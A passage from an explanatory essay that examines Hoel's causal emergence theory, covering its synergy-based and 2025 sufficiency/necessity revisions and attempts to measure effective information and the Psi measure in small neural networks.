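The comparison that favours grouping takes the fine value from the first row and the grouped value from the second. No choice of interventions at the fine level can give more than 1 bit, so grouping reaches that limit but doesn't exceed it. Hoel similarly argues that choosing a coarse model changes the mixture of interventions, just as a sender can change the mixture of signals to get the most information through a communication channel.

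Hoel considers the objection that the experimenter, rather than the system, creates the gain. He replies that nature may also intervene on a system with regular frequencies, so some systems may naturally operate at a coarse scale. For a language model, the text it processes could provide those frequencies. But if we apply one fixed distribution of text to both descriptions, we are again comparing values within a row of the table, where grouping can't add information.

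Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, accept that the total information shared between a system's past and future never rises in a coarser description, but argue that its type can change. Information is redundant if several parts of a system each provide it, and synergistic if it is available only from the parts together. For example, an XOR gate has synergy because neither input alone gives any information about the output. Varley and Hoel compared a single XOR gate with the three simpler gates that can implement it. The fine description, with three gates, had 2.5 bits in total and the coarse one had 1 bit, but a synergy score rose from 0.52 in the fine description to 0.83 in the coarse one.

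They also built pairs of descriptions with equal total information. In all 200 randomly generated systems with a lot of noise, the coarse description was more synergistic. In systems that were almost deterministic, it was often less synergistic. The results also depend on how one measures redundancy, which researchers disagree about. A higher synergy score may be a reason to call a gate "XOR", but it doesn't overcome the objection to the gain in effective information.

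### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that other researchers had criticised the uniform distribution of interventions, and argues that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on it. The new version starts from two older ideas about causes. A cause is sufficient to the degree that it makes its effect likely, and necessary to the degree that the effect would be unlikely without it. For a cause $c$ and an effect $e$,

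$$\text{sufficiency} = P(e \mid c), \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - P(e \mid \text{not } c)$$

A description's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1.

In the four-state system, A is sufficient for the next state to be A, but it isn't fully necessary, because B and C lead there too. With equal interventions, the other three states lead to A two-thirds of the time, so the necessity of A is 1/3. B and C also have a necessity of 1/3, and D has a necessity of 1. The fine description scores $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, and the grouped one scores 1 because G is both sufficient and necessary for its result. If we choose D half of the time, the fine score rises to 0.8 and the grouped score stays at 1, so grouping still raises the score, but by 0.2 instead of 0.5.

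The revised theory is therefore less vulnerable to the objection, but it no longer compares amounts of information. Its claim is now that "the state was in G" identifies the cause of the result better than "the state was B", because A or C would also have produced that result. Hoel still recommends equal interventions at each scale. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains.

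The 2016 theory identifies a single best scale, whereas the 2025 version follows a path from the finest description to a coarser one and records the gain at each step. For this, Hoel also uses a second version of the score, determinism minus degeneracy. In the four-state system, this score is 0.406 at the start, 0.579 after we merge A with B, and 1 after we add C, so the two gains are 0.174 and 0.421 (figures are rounded). Hoel measures how evenly such gains are spread and calls the result emergent complexity. By this measure, a system with gains at many scales is more complex than one with a single large gain.

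This version also detects gains that the older one misses. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random among the states in its current group. The fine and grouped descriptions both have 1 bit of effective information, so the older theory finds no emergence. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1, partly because having more states no longer raises the score. Whether this is an improvement depends on what we want from a description. A network that gives the same answer to many inputs is degenerate in Hoel's sense, so a gain from grouping those inputs may reveal little about how the network computes its answer.

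Finding the best path is also difficult. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140. A network of just 20 on-off neurons has more than a million states. Hoel offers a shortcut based on singular value decomposition, but his examples have at most eight states. He also notes that the theory follows one path at a time and doesn't yet combine paths that group the states differently.

### Measurements in neural networks

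The original formula for effective information doesn't fit neural networks well, because their activations are continuous and each layer's output follows exactly from its input. Getting a useful value requires extra assumptions. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) treats the network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width comes from the network's prediction errors. It also assumes a very large range of possible inputs and divides the result by the number of input dimensions. Different assumptions about the noise or the range would give different values.

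Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, instead divided each neuron's activation into bins. They replaced a layer's activations with random values and measured how much information about those values reached the next layer. One of their two tiny networks classified irises, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other classified handwritten digits from 0 to 4, shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. Even at this size, each measurement took 10 million random samples, and wider layers may need many more.

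Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and was mostly flat once the network began to overfit. When the researchers added unnecessary layers to the digit network, the measures for those layers changed little during training. The measures therefore reflect something about learning. But the researchers compared layers and stages of training, not fine and coarse descriptions of the same network, so their results don't identify a preferred scale. Random activations may also put a layer into states that no real input produces.

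*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different measure, $\Psi$, on a reservoir network, a recurrent network from whose activity a smaller learned representation is extracted. If $r$ is that representation now, $r'$ is the representation one step later, $n_k$ is the present state of neuron $k$, and $I$ is mutual information, then

$$\Psi = I(r;\, r') - \sum_{k} I(n_k;\, r')$$

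A positive $\Psi$ means that the representation carries more information about its own future than the neurons do when their individual contributions are added up. But this sum counts information more than once when neurons share it. If 100 neurons all carry the same bit about the future and the representation carries it too, $\Psi$ is $1 - 100 = -99$. The paper acknowledges that $\Psi$ can be negative in large systems and uses it to track relative changes during training. A rising $\Psi$ could therefore mean that the representation has become more predictive, or only that the neurons have become less redundant.
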